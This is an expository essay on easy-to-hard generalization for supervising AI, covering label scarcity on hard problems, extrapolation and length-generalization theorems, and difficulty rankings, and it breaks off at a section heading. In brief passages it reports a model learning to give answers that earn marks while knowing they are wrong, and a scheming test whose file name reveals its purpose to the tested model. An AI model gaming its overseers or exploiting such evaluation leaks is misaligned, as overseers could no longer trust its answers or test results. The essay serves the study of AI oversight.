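# Whether harder problems differ from easy ones in ways that extrapolation theory covers

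## Why the form of difficulty matters for supervising AI

Developers of AI systems rely heavily on labels. A label is a judgment attached to an example, such as the correct answer to a question, a mark of right or wrong on a proposed solution, or a preference for one of two replies. A language model first learns from a large amount of text (pretraining), and its developers then use labels to shape how it answers (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning works well when the labels are right, as they mostly are on easy problems. On hard problems, where an AI system would be most useful, people make mistakes, disagree or run out of time.

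One proposed way around this is easy-to-hard generalization, which means performing well on hard problems after training only on labels for easy ones. Whether to expect it depends on how the hard problems differ from the easy ones. Some are larger versions of easy problems, with more digits, more steps or more lines of code. Others may need an idea that appears in none of the easy ones. Researchers have proved theorems about larger versions and about new combinations of known parts, but these theorems mostly don't cover problems that need a new idea.

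### Why labels run out

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes three ways supervision goes wrong at the edge of human knowledge. Labels become noisy, because experts disagree about the solution even while agreeing that one exists. They become expensive, because they require specialists' time or laboratory experiments. They also contain systematic errors, when overseers keep making the same mistake. Money helps with the first two problems, since a developer can average over many experts or pay for the experiment. It does little for systematic errors, because more labels from people who share a misconception will repeat it. Anthropic compares the model to a student with a less intelligent teacher, who can learn to write the answers that earn marks while knowing that they are wrong.

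Experts already often err on questions with objective answers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people with or studying for a PhD get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized physics problems wrong.

People supervising a model may only need to check its work, which is often easier than doing it, but Wei lists exceptions in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that human evaluation grows more costly as models' written reasoning gets longer.

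Mathematics ought to be the easiest field to check, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but even there correctness labels have started to run short. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, written largely by an unreleased model. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that several have since been retracted or amended, and that a senior colleague of its author found one of the papers unintelligible. Only about 300 of the results are in a form that a computer can check, and researchers expect that validating the whole set could take years, according to *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* (Tom's Hardware).

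Even when a computer checks a proof, people still have to make judgments, such as whether the checked version matches the written one. OpenAI accompanied its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem with a version in Lean, a language in which software can verify each step of a proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the written paper, the Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. A committee of five physicists is withholding the text of another claimed result, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, until its members are convinced that it is correct.

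Most work that people want to supervise can't be checked by a tool like Lean. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One of their examples is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about the safety of a larger one. They argue that training on human approval makes the problem worse, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

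Here, an *oversight target* is a task whose results people want to supervise but cannot reliably check, such as finding a subtle bug or judging a new research claim.

### Training on the easy part

A developer can leave labels on hard tasks out of training if they are bad. Anthropic recommends easy-to-hard generalization especially when those labels would be systematically wrong, because a model that never trains on them isn't rewarded for imitating their errors.

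Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels. They supplied questions, solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only questions for levels 4 and 5. They distinguish this from weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weak supervisor labels the hard problems unreliably, in the hope that a stronger model will do better than those labels.

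The two approaches have the same goal. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, says he wants a model to learn the concept of truth from questions that people can answer and apply it to questions that they cannot. He concedes that using such a method where nobody can evaluate the results requires a "leap of faith on generalization", which he is not fond of. Bowkis and colleagues name generalization and scalable oversight as the two leading candidates for training on hard-to-supervise tasks. Scalable oversight methods strengthen the supervisor, for instance by splitting a task into pieces that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues also note that nobody can measure generalization directly on a task that nobody can grade. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026)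 tested current techniques under three realistic complications and found that none was reliable across all three.

With so little direct evidence available at the point of use, a theorem would be worth a good deal.

### Support and extrapolation

The *support* of a training distribution is the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. If a model learns addition from random pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, the support is all one million such pairs. The pair 347 and 582 is in the support even if it never appeared in the training sample.

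*Extrapolation* is prediction on inputs outside the support, such as when the same model is asked for 51,207 + 88,914. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation error formally. Let *g* be the true rule, *f* the trained model, *D* the support and *X* a larger domain that contains *D*. The extrapolation error is the expected loss between *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) over test inputs *x* drawn from the part of *X* outside *D*. A model extrapolates well when this error is small.

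Training data alone cannot determine how a function behaves outside the range the data covers. Suppose one rule adds any two numbers, and another adds them if both are below 1,000 and returns zero otherwise. If the training distribution only produces numbers below 1,000, both rules fit every possible example, so more data of the same kind will never separate them. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) contains a general version of this observation, and *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) concludes that "an extrapolation assumption is needed". It assumes that the unknown function's derivatives are no more extreme outside the observed range than inside it. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) gives a simpler case, in which the true relationship is linear and the learner fits a linear function, so the fit carries over to new magnitudes. Every guarantee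 about extrapolation therefore depends on assumptions about the problem and the learner, as well as on the amount of data.

Easy-to-hard generalization differs from extrapolation because it starts from a ranking by difficulty. For example, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes training a model on three-step planning problems and testing it on five-step ones. Whether a harder problem lies outside the support depends on which data one means. A level-5 competition problem lies outside the support of a fine-tuning set restricted to levels 1 to 3, but the pretraining text may have included thousands of level-5 problems with worked solutions. Success on the level-5 problem would then be easy-to-hard generalization from the fine-tuning labels without being extrapolation from all the data the model was trained on.

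### An argument with two premises

The case for expecting training on easy problems to carry over to oversight targets can borrow from the theorems as follows.

- Premise 1: when problems grow along a structural axis and certain stated conditions hold, theorems guarantee that a learner trained on the smaller problems will succeed on the larger ones.
- Premise 2: the difficulty of oversight targets is growth along such an axis.
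- Conclusion: training on easy problems will carry over to oversight targets.

A *structural axis* is a property of a problem that can grow while the rule for solving it stays the same. Examples are length, size, depth, magnitude and the number of parts combined. In the addition example, the axis is the number of digits, and the rule is to add column by column and carry. *Length generalization* is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. *Compositional generalization* is correct performance on new combinations of parts that were each seen in training.

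Premise 1 is true as worded. After extending its results to longer inputs, *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) calls the extension "a conditional transfer statement" and says it does not prove that arbitrary pretrained models generalize to greater lengths. Drawing the conclusion for a particular model and task also requires showing that the conditions hold for both.

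Premise 2 gets much less attention; writers usually assume it. Sun and colleagues present their split of MATH as a simulation of the real situation, in which people have many solved problems alongside open ones such as the Millennium Prize Problems. They give no argument that the step from level 3 to level 5 resembles the step from level 5 to an open problem. It might not, because contest problems come from people who already know a solution, whereas a problem is on the Millennium list because the methods experts had tried failed to solve it. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* includes the premise in its definition of easy-to-hard generalization, which is carrying out the same procedure at a different complexity. That definition is reasonable for a planning benchmark, but it leaves open whether the term applies to research questions at all.

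There are reasons to doubt the premise in general. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out that difficulty depends on who is solving the problem, so a difficulty ranking need not follow any property of the problems themselves. Ansh Radhakrishnan, in an Alignment Forum post on combining scalable oversight with weak-to-strong generalization, questions whether the tasks people can evaluate are systematically easier than the ones they can't. He suggests that designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as hard as AI safety research, and that people may be better at judging the protocols only because more labor has gone into that field. If so, moving from one to the other changes the subject without increasing the difficulty, which he calls "domain generalization". He expects this kind of transfer to be easier to get, which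 is good news for supervision, but theorems about longer inputs would not explain it.

Tools may also make Premise 2 less likely to hold. Where software can check every step of an argument, length alone no longer prevents labeling. The problems that still need a supervisor would then tend to be hard in some other way. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is.

If Premise 2 is false for some target, the theorems no longer support the conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, because a model might succeed on such a target for reasons that no existing theorem describes, but we could only learn this from experiments.

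### A bug and a research question, each in three versions

Two examples recur in the following sections. The first is a code bug called use-after-free, in which a program returns a block of memory to the system and later reads from it. A reviewer, human or machine, has learned to recognize this bug from labelled examples. In the easy ones, the return and the read are a few lines apart.

In the first hard version, forty function calls in a dozen files separate the release of the memory from the read. The rule is still to follow the block and see whether anything touches it after its release, but the reviewer has to keep track of the block through a much longer trace.

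In the second version, the reviewer has also seen data races, in which two parts of a program run at once and access the same data in an uncontrolled order. The new bug combines the two known faults, which appeared only separately in the training examples. One part of the program releases memory while another is still reading it, and the program fails only when the timing is unlucky.

The third version is a kind of fault that nobody has named. Bowkis and colleagues give an example that comes close. An AI agent writes a test of whether another model is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden goal, and saves the test in a file called scheming_test.py. The code may run exactly as intended, but the file name can reveal the test's purpose to the tested model, which spoils the result. They think a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer would be unlikely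 to look for it. They have now described it, so whether a fault counts as unnamed depends on the date and the body of data in question. A skeptic could also call this an old fault, leaked information, in an unfamiliar place, which would make it a combination after all. The line between a combination and a new kind of fault is hard to draw, and a good part of the dispute over Premise 2 depends on it.

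In the second example, the oversight target is to judge whether a proposed answer to a research question is right. In the first version, the answer needs a longer proof that uses familiar methods. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, shows how hard a long proof can be to check. It ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees could not certify it as a whole, as The Indian Express recounts in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. In the second version, the answer combines known methods that nobody had put together before, such as a counting technique from one field and an estimate from another, each standard among specialists in its own field.

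The third version needs a new idea. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Suppose someone in 1880 had trained a model on every physics question that experts could then answer confidently. Many of the labels would have depended on the assumption that the aether existed. Longer calculations based on that assumption would not alone have led physicists to abandon it. That took Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

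In each example, a teacher could call all three versions "hard". *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) draws a similar distinction between recombining known skills and acquiring new operations.

### Five senses of "hard to label"

Everyday talk of difficulty blurs these versions further. Hase and colleagues list five things that people may mean when they call a problem hard to label:

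1. Only people with specialized training can solve it.
2. It takes people longer to solve.
3. People are less certain that their final answer is correct.
4. People with similar expertise disagree about the answer, while agreeing that an objective answer exists.
5. Experts know a reliable way to get the answer, but the method is costly or its results are noisy, as with a scientific experiment.

All five senses describe the labeller's situation, and none determines the form of the problem. The use-after-free bug spread over a dozen files is hard in the second sense and probably the third. The bug that depends on timing may be hard in the same two senses, although it differs from the training examples by combination rather than length. The first sense, specialized training, can mean knowing an idea that outsiders don't, or just being fluent in a long routine.

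Hase and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. It leaves out problems that labellers agree on but get wrong, and this omission matters for oversight. In senses three and four, the labellers' doubt or disagreement reveals the difficulty, so a developer could set those problems aside and train on the rest. But physicists in 1880 largely agreed about the aether. Their labels would have been consistent and quick to collect, and a developer sorting problems by how reliably people could label them would have classed many of those questions as easy.

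## What existing extrapolation results assume and guarantee

Premise 1 draws on theorems about extrapolating to larger numbers and longer sequences than those in training, and to new combinations of familiar parts. Each theorem sets conditions on the rule that produces the right answers, the model that must learn the rule, and the training data. Some conditions are mild, but others exclude tasks as ordinary as adding two long numbers.

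### Larger numbers

Suppose we train a neural network on examples of *f*(*x*) = *x*² with *x* between −1 and 1, then test it on the same function at *x* = 10. Whether the network gets the answer right depends largely on its activation function, the non-linear operation that each unit applies to its input. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, and with enough pieces it can approximate *x*² as closely as we like between −1 and 1.

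Xu and colleagues proved that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along every ray from the origin. At distance *t* along the ray, the difference between the network's slope and the line's slope shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines also fitted the predictions almost perfectly, starting just outside the training data.

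If the network leaves the training range at *x* = 1 with the curve's slope there, which is 2, it predicts 2*x* − 1 from then on. At *x* = 2 this gives 3 instead of 4, and at *x* = 10 it gives 19 instead of 100. The error is (*x* − 1)², and a steeper line would still fall below the curve at large enough *x*. More examples between −1 and 1 wouldn't help, since they improve the fit only where it is already good.

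Xu and colleagues also proved that if the true rule is linear and the training distribution covers every direction from the origin, the network's predictions approach the true function everywhere as the number of examples grows. With one input, this means having examples on both sides of zero. The condition is more demanding with more inputs. In their experiments, errors grew much larger when they held one input constant or restricted some inputs to negative values. Ordinary linear regression needs less coverage because it can represent only linear functions. A ReLU network can bend in directions the training data doesn't cover, so it needs examples in those directions to rule out the bends.

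Changing the activation function changes the outcome for *x*². If each unit squares its input, a two-layer network can only compute functions of the form *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, and any three different examples determine *a*, *b* and *c*. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, such networks extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks with the same units did not. Four-layer networks square their inputs three times, which allows terms up to *x*⁸. If training leaves a term of 0.001*x*⁸, the prediction shifts by 0.001 at *x* = 1, which would hardly affect the training loss, and by 100,000 at *x* = 10.

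A developer can also compute *x*² beforehand and supply it as an input, so that the network only has to learn a straight line. Graph neural networks, which operate on nodes and the links between them, can find shortest paths on larger graphs than they trained on when their designers build in a step that takes a minimum. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) likewise treats success as dependent on the structure of the graphs and the task.

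In all these cases, somebody already knew that the rule involved a square or a minimum. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right non-linearity often takes subject expertise or a long search. They suggest that pretraining on unlabelled data may also supply useful non-linearities, but they don't prove it. This would matter for language models, whose pretraining text covers far more than their labelled fine-tuning data.

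### Longer inputs

Language models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of symbols and, at each position, take weighted averages of information from earlier positions (attention). Transformers trained on short sequences handle longer ones on some tasks but fail on others that look just as simple. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains much of this difference with C-RASP, a small programming language. If a task has a C-RASP program, a transformer can perform it by the same method at every length.

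At each position, a C-RASP program can check which symbol is there and count how many positions so far meet some condition. It can add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine yes-or-no results with "and" and "not". An extended version can also look at nearby positions and check whether a position's number fits a repeating pattern, such as being even.

One example task is deciding whether a string of *a*'s and *b*'s has more *a*'s than *b*'s. A program for this task counts the *a*'s, counts the *b*'s and compares the two counts at the last position. For *aabab*, it compares 3 with 2 and answers yes. The program doesn't refer to the string's length, so the same few lines work on a string of a million symbols.

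Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of *a*'s in a string is even. Huang and colleagues prove that it has no C-RASP program, even in the extended version. Comparing counts can show that one number exceeds another, but the answer to parity flips with every additional *a*. A program that checks the count against each odd number up to 49 would fail on a string with 51 *a*'s. Checking for even positions helps only when the string contains nothing but *a*'s, because the count then equals the position.

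The guarantee for tasks inside C-RASP comes from an idealized learning procedure:

1. For each length *n*, the learner considers transformers that can read inputs of up to *n* symbols and that compute in the same way wherever in this window the input starts.
2. It keeps those that give exactly the right output on every possible input of up to *n*/2 symbols.
3. From these it picks one whose complexity score is close to the lowest available. The score rises with the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions.

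Huang and colleagues prove that if the task has a C-RASP program, then once *n* is large enough, every transformer picked in this way is right on all inputs of up to *n* symbols, where *n* is twice the training length. The true rule has a fixed complexity, so the score of the chosen transformers stays below some limit, and only finitely many different algorithms fit under that limit. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some string, and the learner discards it once training includes strings that long. Because there are finitely many wrong algorithms, eventually only right ones remain.

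Actual training uses a sample of the short inputs instead of all of them, and gradient descent may not find the transformer with the lowest score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, but their predictions still held in experiments. They trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. Of 17 benchmark languages (sets of strings that the model has to recognize), the transformers generalized on all 13 that have a C-RASP program and failed on the four that provably have none.

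The same theory excludes addition from its guarantee. If the guarantee covers a rule, two people can each take half of an input of length *N*, and the person with the first half can send the other a summary that is enough to finish the computation and whose length grows only with the logarithm of *N*. To add two numbers, the second person needs practically every digit of the first number, so the summary must grow in proportion to *N*. Copying an arbitrary string has the same problem.

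This theorem therefore gives no guarantee for addition with more digits, the earlier example of growth along a structural axis, although models can still succeed at it. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier experiments in which models trained on 15-digit addition could not add 20-digit numbers, while models trained on 30 digits generalized to 60.

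### How long the training inputs must be

The guarantee of Huang and colleagues begins at "some length", but Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that a developer cannot, in general, work out what that length is.

Two C-RASP programs up to a given size may agree on every short string and first disagree on a very long one. To be sure which program is right, a learner has to see strings long enough to separate every such pair. A sufficient length exists because there are only finitely many programs up to that size, but no algorithm can compute this length, or even an upper bound on it, from the size.

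The proof shows that for any polynomial equation in whole numbers, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution. Such a program can express multiplication by counting. A string with *n* copies of *x*, followed by *m* blocks that each contain *n* copies of *z*, has *n* × *m* copies of *z*, and the program can compare counts to check that every block has the right size. An algorithm that computed the training length would therefore also decide which of these equations have solutions, and Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no algorithm can do that. The argument needs only programs that nest one count inside another, with no deeper nesting. So no general procedure can certify that a transformer of this kind has been trained on long enough inputs.

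For a restricted fragment of C-RASP, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues do give a limit on the training length needed. Programs in this fragment can't subtract counts, so they can only count up to a fixed threshold. Training on strings whose length is exponential in the size of the program is enough, and in the worst case the learner needs a string that long. For example, a program that accepts only the string of one million *a*'s is tiny, because one million takes 20 digits to write in binary, but the only string it accepts has a million symbols.

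The fragment matches transformers that round all their numbers to a fixed precision, as real hardware does. It excludes comparing the number of *a*'s with the number of *b*'s when both can grow without limit. Earlier work covers that task separately and requires only fairly short training strings, with length quadratic in the largest constant the program may contain.

A C-RASP program exists for parity restricted to strings with at most 50 *a*'s, since it can list the cases. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalize to longer strings, but in experiments they don't. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) look for an explanation in the number of training examples. For the fragment, and for programs with a single level of counting, they lower the known upper bound on the number of examples needed from doubly exponential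 in the program's size to exponential.

The length of a program for parity with at most *k* *a*'s grows as a power of *k*, so the new limit grows exponentially with *k*. Checking whether a string has more than *k* *a*'s takes a much shorter program, because it only has to include the number *k*, so the limit grows only as a power of *k*. Transformers generalized much better on this counting task in the experiments. The result fits this difference well but doesn't fully explain it, because it only shows how many examples are enough. Proving that restricted parity must fail with fewer would require a lower bound.

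For one large family of tasks, recognizing regular languages, an algorithm can now determine in advance whether the guarantee applies. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognize while reading one symbol at a time. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program, in time polynomial in the number of different effects that a string can have on the machine's state. The answer is often hard to guess. For example, strings built from *ab* and *bbaa* look much like strings built from *ab* and *aabb*, but transformers generalize very differently on the two.

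The experiments tested the classification on 125 regular languages, with training strings of up to 50 symbols and test strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for languages with a C-RASP program and collapsed soon after length 50 for the others. The procedure favoured success, because the settings for each language were those that did best on the longest test strings, and the plots show the best of several successful runs. The positive results therefore show that training can find a good solution, but they are weaker evidence of what a typical run would find.

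### One bug, with and without a guarantee

The algorithm needs a task in the form of a regular language, and few oversight targets come in that form. The use-after-free bug, in which a program reads memory it has already released, can be simplified to fit. The simplified version represents a program's run as a list of events that concern one block of memory: *a* for an allocation, *b* for a release, *r* for a read and *e* for anything else.

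If allocations and releases always alternate, a read is faulty exactly when equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s come before it. A C-RASP program can make this comparison at every read, so the theory predicts that a transformer trained on short lists will succeed on long ones. A supervisor would hope for this when forty function calls separate the release from the read.

Now suppose that the program reads through a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address. The program can redirect the pointer to valid memory (*a*) or released memory (*b*) any number of times and in any order. A read is faulty if the most recent redirection was to released memory, so counting is no longer enough to tell whether a read is faulty. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can tell whether the last symbol other than *e* was a *b*.

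In both forms of the bug, harder examples have longer lists but follow the same rule. The theorem gives a guarantee only for the form with strict alternation. Describing the harder examples as "the same bug, just longer" is therefore accurate for both forms but doesn't establish whether the theorem applies. Real code review adds further obstacles, such as working out the list of events from the source code.

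### Written steps and pretrained models

Language models often write intermediate steps before they answer. This practice, called chain of thought, changes which tasks have a C-RASP program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof et al., 2026) gives such a program for parity. To find out whether 1101 contains an even number of 1s, the model writes "even", "odd", "even", "odd". It stops as soon as it has written more words than there are 1s, and the last word is the answer. Each step only requires comparing these two counts.

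Kraus and colleagues prove that if the model writes its steps in a fixed vocabulary, the guarantee covers no problems outside TC⁰, the class that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Most researchers believe that evaluating a long formula of nested "and"s and "or"s lies outside this class. The guarantee extends to anything a computer can calculate if the model has an unlimited supply of labels for places in memory and records each change of a value instead of the value itself. Recording changes would also handle the redirected pointer, because the model would write down only the switches between valid and released memory, and these do alternate.

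In the experiments, transformers trained from scratch with ordinary written steps did not generalize to longer problems on parity, formula evaluation or tracking a series of permutations. The results improved when the steps included labels and a record of changes. Whether the guarantee covers a longer problem can therefore depend on the notation used for the steps as well as on the problem.

Most of these experiments use small transformers that learn a single task. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested the predictions on large pretrained models released in 2024, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The models copied strings of up to 50 symbols almost perfectly even when symbols repeated, although that task has no C-RASP program. When they copied paragraphs of Latin filler text about 500 tokens long, they made mistakes mainly after words with more than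 one possible continuation, where the theory predicts errors. They also did badly at finding the symbol next to the first occurrence of another symbol, a task that does have a C-RASP program. So a C-RASP program shows that a transformer could learn to handle longer inputs, but a given pretrained model may not have learned to. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining strengthens some abilities without removing the underlying limits on length.

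### New combinations of known parts

An input can also lie outside the support because its parts, all familiar, have never appeared together. Take a rule that adds one contribution from each of two parts, *f*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*). The learner knows that the rule has this form but doesn't know *u* or *v*. Training supplies three values:

- *f*(1, 1) = 3
- *f*(1, 2) = 5
- *f*(2, 1) = 7

Changing *b* from 1 to 2 adds 2 when *a* is 1. If the rule is additive, the same change must add 2 for every value of *a*, so *f*(2, 2) = 7 + 2 = 9. The learner can be certain of this without having seen the pair (2, 2).

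The saving is large when there are many values. If *a* and *b* can each take 100 values, there are 10,000 pairs, and 199 well-chosen ones determine the rest. However, the chosen pairs must be linked through shared values of *a* or *b*. If training supplied only *f*(1, 1) = 3 and *f*(2, 2) = 9, both values of *a* and both values of *b* would appear, but *f*(1, 2) could be any number, as long as *f*(1, 2) and *f*(2, 1) added up to 12. Even in this simple case, seeing every part in training is not enough, though it is all that the definition of compositional generalization requires.

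The inference fails if the parts interact. Adding a term that equals *w* for (2, 2) and zero for every other pair leaves the three training values unchanged but makes the right answer 9 + *w*. Further training on the same three pairs could not determine *w*.

The prediction depends on the assumed form as much as on the data. If the two contributions multiply instead of adding, the same three training values give *f*(2, 2) = 5 × 7 ÷ 3, or about 11.7. *Learning to Extrapolate* proves a similar result for rules that are sums of a few such products, showing that training on three blocks of a table of pairs limits the error on the fourth block.

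The timing-dependent version of the use-after-free bug combines a release of memory with two parts of a program running at once. If each ingredient looks suspicious on its own, a reviewer that adds up the suspicion from each will flag the combination. But if each looks harmless without the other, the fault is entirely in the interaction term, which the reviewer can't learn from examples that contain only one ingredient. Both cases fit the description "new combination of known parts", so we can't tell from that description which one applies.

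### Changes that don't affect the label

*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that several groups have studied compositional generalization by assuming additive or similar structure. The paper instead leaves the form of the function that generates the inputs open and makes an assumption about the label.

Kong and colleagues model each input as the product of hidden factors. In a photograph of an animal, one group of factors determines the kind of animal, and another determines the background, lighting and camera angle. They assume that the label depends only on the first group, and that the test photograph's values for those factors already occurred in training. Only the background factors move outside the training support. If the learner can recover the kind of animal from the new photograph, it can reuse what it learned about labels unchanged.

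Recovery is provably possible under either of two conditions. If the shifting factors affect only a limited part of the input, the shift can be any size. A cow, for example, remains recognizable on the moon. If the shifting factors can affect every pixel, as the camera angle does, the classes have to stay distinguishable and the shift has to stay moderate, because a cat seen from behind might be mistaken for another animal.

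The theorem of Kong and colleagues therefore applies only when the factor that shifts does not determine the label. They state that extrapolation is impossible when it does. The theorem does not cover the *x*² example, where the size of *x* both shifts and determines the answer. It also does not cover longer strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, because the additional symbols can change which letter is in the majority.

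Their claim of impossibility holds only within their own model, which places no restriction on how the label depends on the hidden factors. The linear result of Xu and colleagues is a counterexample outside that model. In their setting, the shifting quantity determines the answer, and the network still predicts it correctly because the linear form and the coverage of the training data allow only one answer.

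For supervision, this suggests asking whether what makes a problem unfamiliar also determines its label. Unfamiliar variable names don't determine whether code has a bug, so a reviewer that makes mistakes because of them has the kind of problem that Kong and colleagues address. The distance between a release and a faulty read doesn't determine it either, but spreading a bug over a dozen files changes most of what the reviewer reads, so only the guarantee for moderate shifts could apply, if any does. In the case of the aether, the idea the physicists were missing did determine the right answers.

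### The shared form of the assumptions

All these results assume that one rule produces the right answers in both training and testing, and that the rule's building blocks stay the same. For example, a linear function has the same coefficients, a C-RASP program has the same lines for longer strings, an additive rule has the same *u* and *v*, and an animal is the same animal against a new background. Testing changes only how large the inputs are, how many times the rule applies its steps, which parts are combined, or what surrounds them. None of the theorems covers a learner that has to find an operation it has never needed before.

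A fixed rule is not enough to guarantee extrapolation, though. Adding longer numbers follows a fixed rule but falls outside C-RASP. Squaring larger numbers also follows one, but a ReLU network gets it wrong. A linear rule can fail to carry over when the training data lies on one side of zero. In each case the problem grows along a structural axis, but either the rule doesn't match the architecture or the training data doesn't cover enough cases. A developer who has shown that hard bugs are just longer versions of easy ones has therefore shown only part of what Premise 1 requires.

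The remaining checks are hard to do for a large language model. Its developer usually can't write down the rule for spotting a bug, and so has no formula or program to compare with the conditions. The proofs also assume idealized training procedures that differ from the one that produced the model.

Models can also succeed where no theorem applies, as when they generalize from 30-digit to 60-digit addition. But a developer learns this by testing the model on 60-digit sums, whose answers are easy to check, unlike answers to oversight targets.

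The conditions differ a good deal from one result to the next:

| What grows | What must stay fixed | What training must cover | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of the inputs (Xu and colleagues) | A linear rule, learned by an idealized two-layer ReLU network | Every direction from the origin | With enough examples, predictions approach the true value at any distance |
| Length, for tasks with a C-RASP program (Huang and colleagues) | The program, and the way the transformer computes wherever the input starts | Every input up to half the window length, once the window passes an unknown size | Right answers up to the full window length |
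| Length, for programs that count only to a threshold (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues) | A program of known maximum size | Every string up to a length exponential in that size | The exact rule, at every length |
| Length, with written steps (Kraus and colleagues) | A computable rule and a suitable notation, with an unlimited supply of labels | Correct written solutions up to an unknown size | Correct steps on longer problems |
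| New pairs, under an additive rule | Both contributions, with no interaction | Pairs that link all the values to one another | The exact answer for every pair |
| New pairs, under a sum of a few products (*Learning to Extrapolate*) | The products and their number | Three of the four blocks of pairs | Error on the fourth block within a constant multiple of the training error |
| Distance of background factors from the training range (Kong and colleagues) | The factors that determine the label, and their link to it | The values of those factors that occur in testing | The right label, at any distance if the shift affects little of the input, and only near the training range if it can affect all of it |

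## Whether a difficulty ranking measures one property of problems

We can rank any set of problems by how many solvers fail each one. If we gave a hundred people a long multiplication, a riddle and a question about medieval Polish kings, we would get an order from easiest to hardest, but no single property of the problems would increase along that order. The multiplication is hard because it is long, the riddle because it contains a trick, and the history question because few people have read about the subject.

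A *difficulty score* is a number used to rank problems by how hard they are for some group of solvers, or by a feature such as solution length. Premise 2 says that difficulty grows along a structural axis, so it requires more than a score. Most experiments on easy-to-hard generalization start from a difficulty score, so their relevance to Premise 2 depends on what the score measures.

### Random satisfiability problems

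Difficulty does not always follow a structural axis, even when problems consist only of variables and constraints. A satisfiability problem has a list of variables, each either true or false, and a list of constraints. In the version called 3-SAT, each constraint names three variables and rules out one of the eight ways of setting them. For example, "*x* or *y* or not *z*" rules out only the setting where *x* and *y* are false and *z* is true. The task is to find a setting that meets every constraint or show that none exists.

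Suppose a problem has 100 variables and randomly chosen constraints. The variables have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 10³⁰. Each constraint removes an eighth of the remaining settings on average, so *m* constraints leave an average of 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)ᵐ.

- With 200 constraints, about 3 × 10¹⁸ settings remain, and a search program soon finds one.
- With 430 constraints, the average is about 150,000, but a minority of problems with very many solutions pushes it up. Roughly half of the problems have no solution at all.
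- With 1,000 constraints, the average is about 10⁻²⁸, so practically no problem has a solution. A search program can show this fairly quickly, because it runs into contradictions after setting only a few variables.

Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that standard search programs take longest on problems with an intermediate number of constraints per variable, about 4.3. Near this ratio, the program often sets many variables before it reaches a contradiction, then has to go back and try again.

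Across the three cases, the number of variables stays the same and the number of constraints rises, but the difficulty rises and then falls. If a developer trained a model on the easier half of these problems and tested it on the harder half, the training set would include problems with 1,000 constraints and the test set would include problems with 430. So success on the test set would not show that the model can handle more constraints than it saw in training.

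Near the peak, running time also grows steeply with the number of variables. A small problem near the peak can therefore take as long as a far larger one away from it, and a ranking based on running time would give the two similar scores. All these problems follow the same rule, so a ranking can fail to track a single structural property even when no problem in it needs a new concept.

### Item response theory

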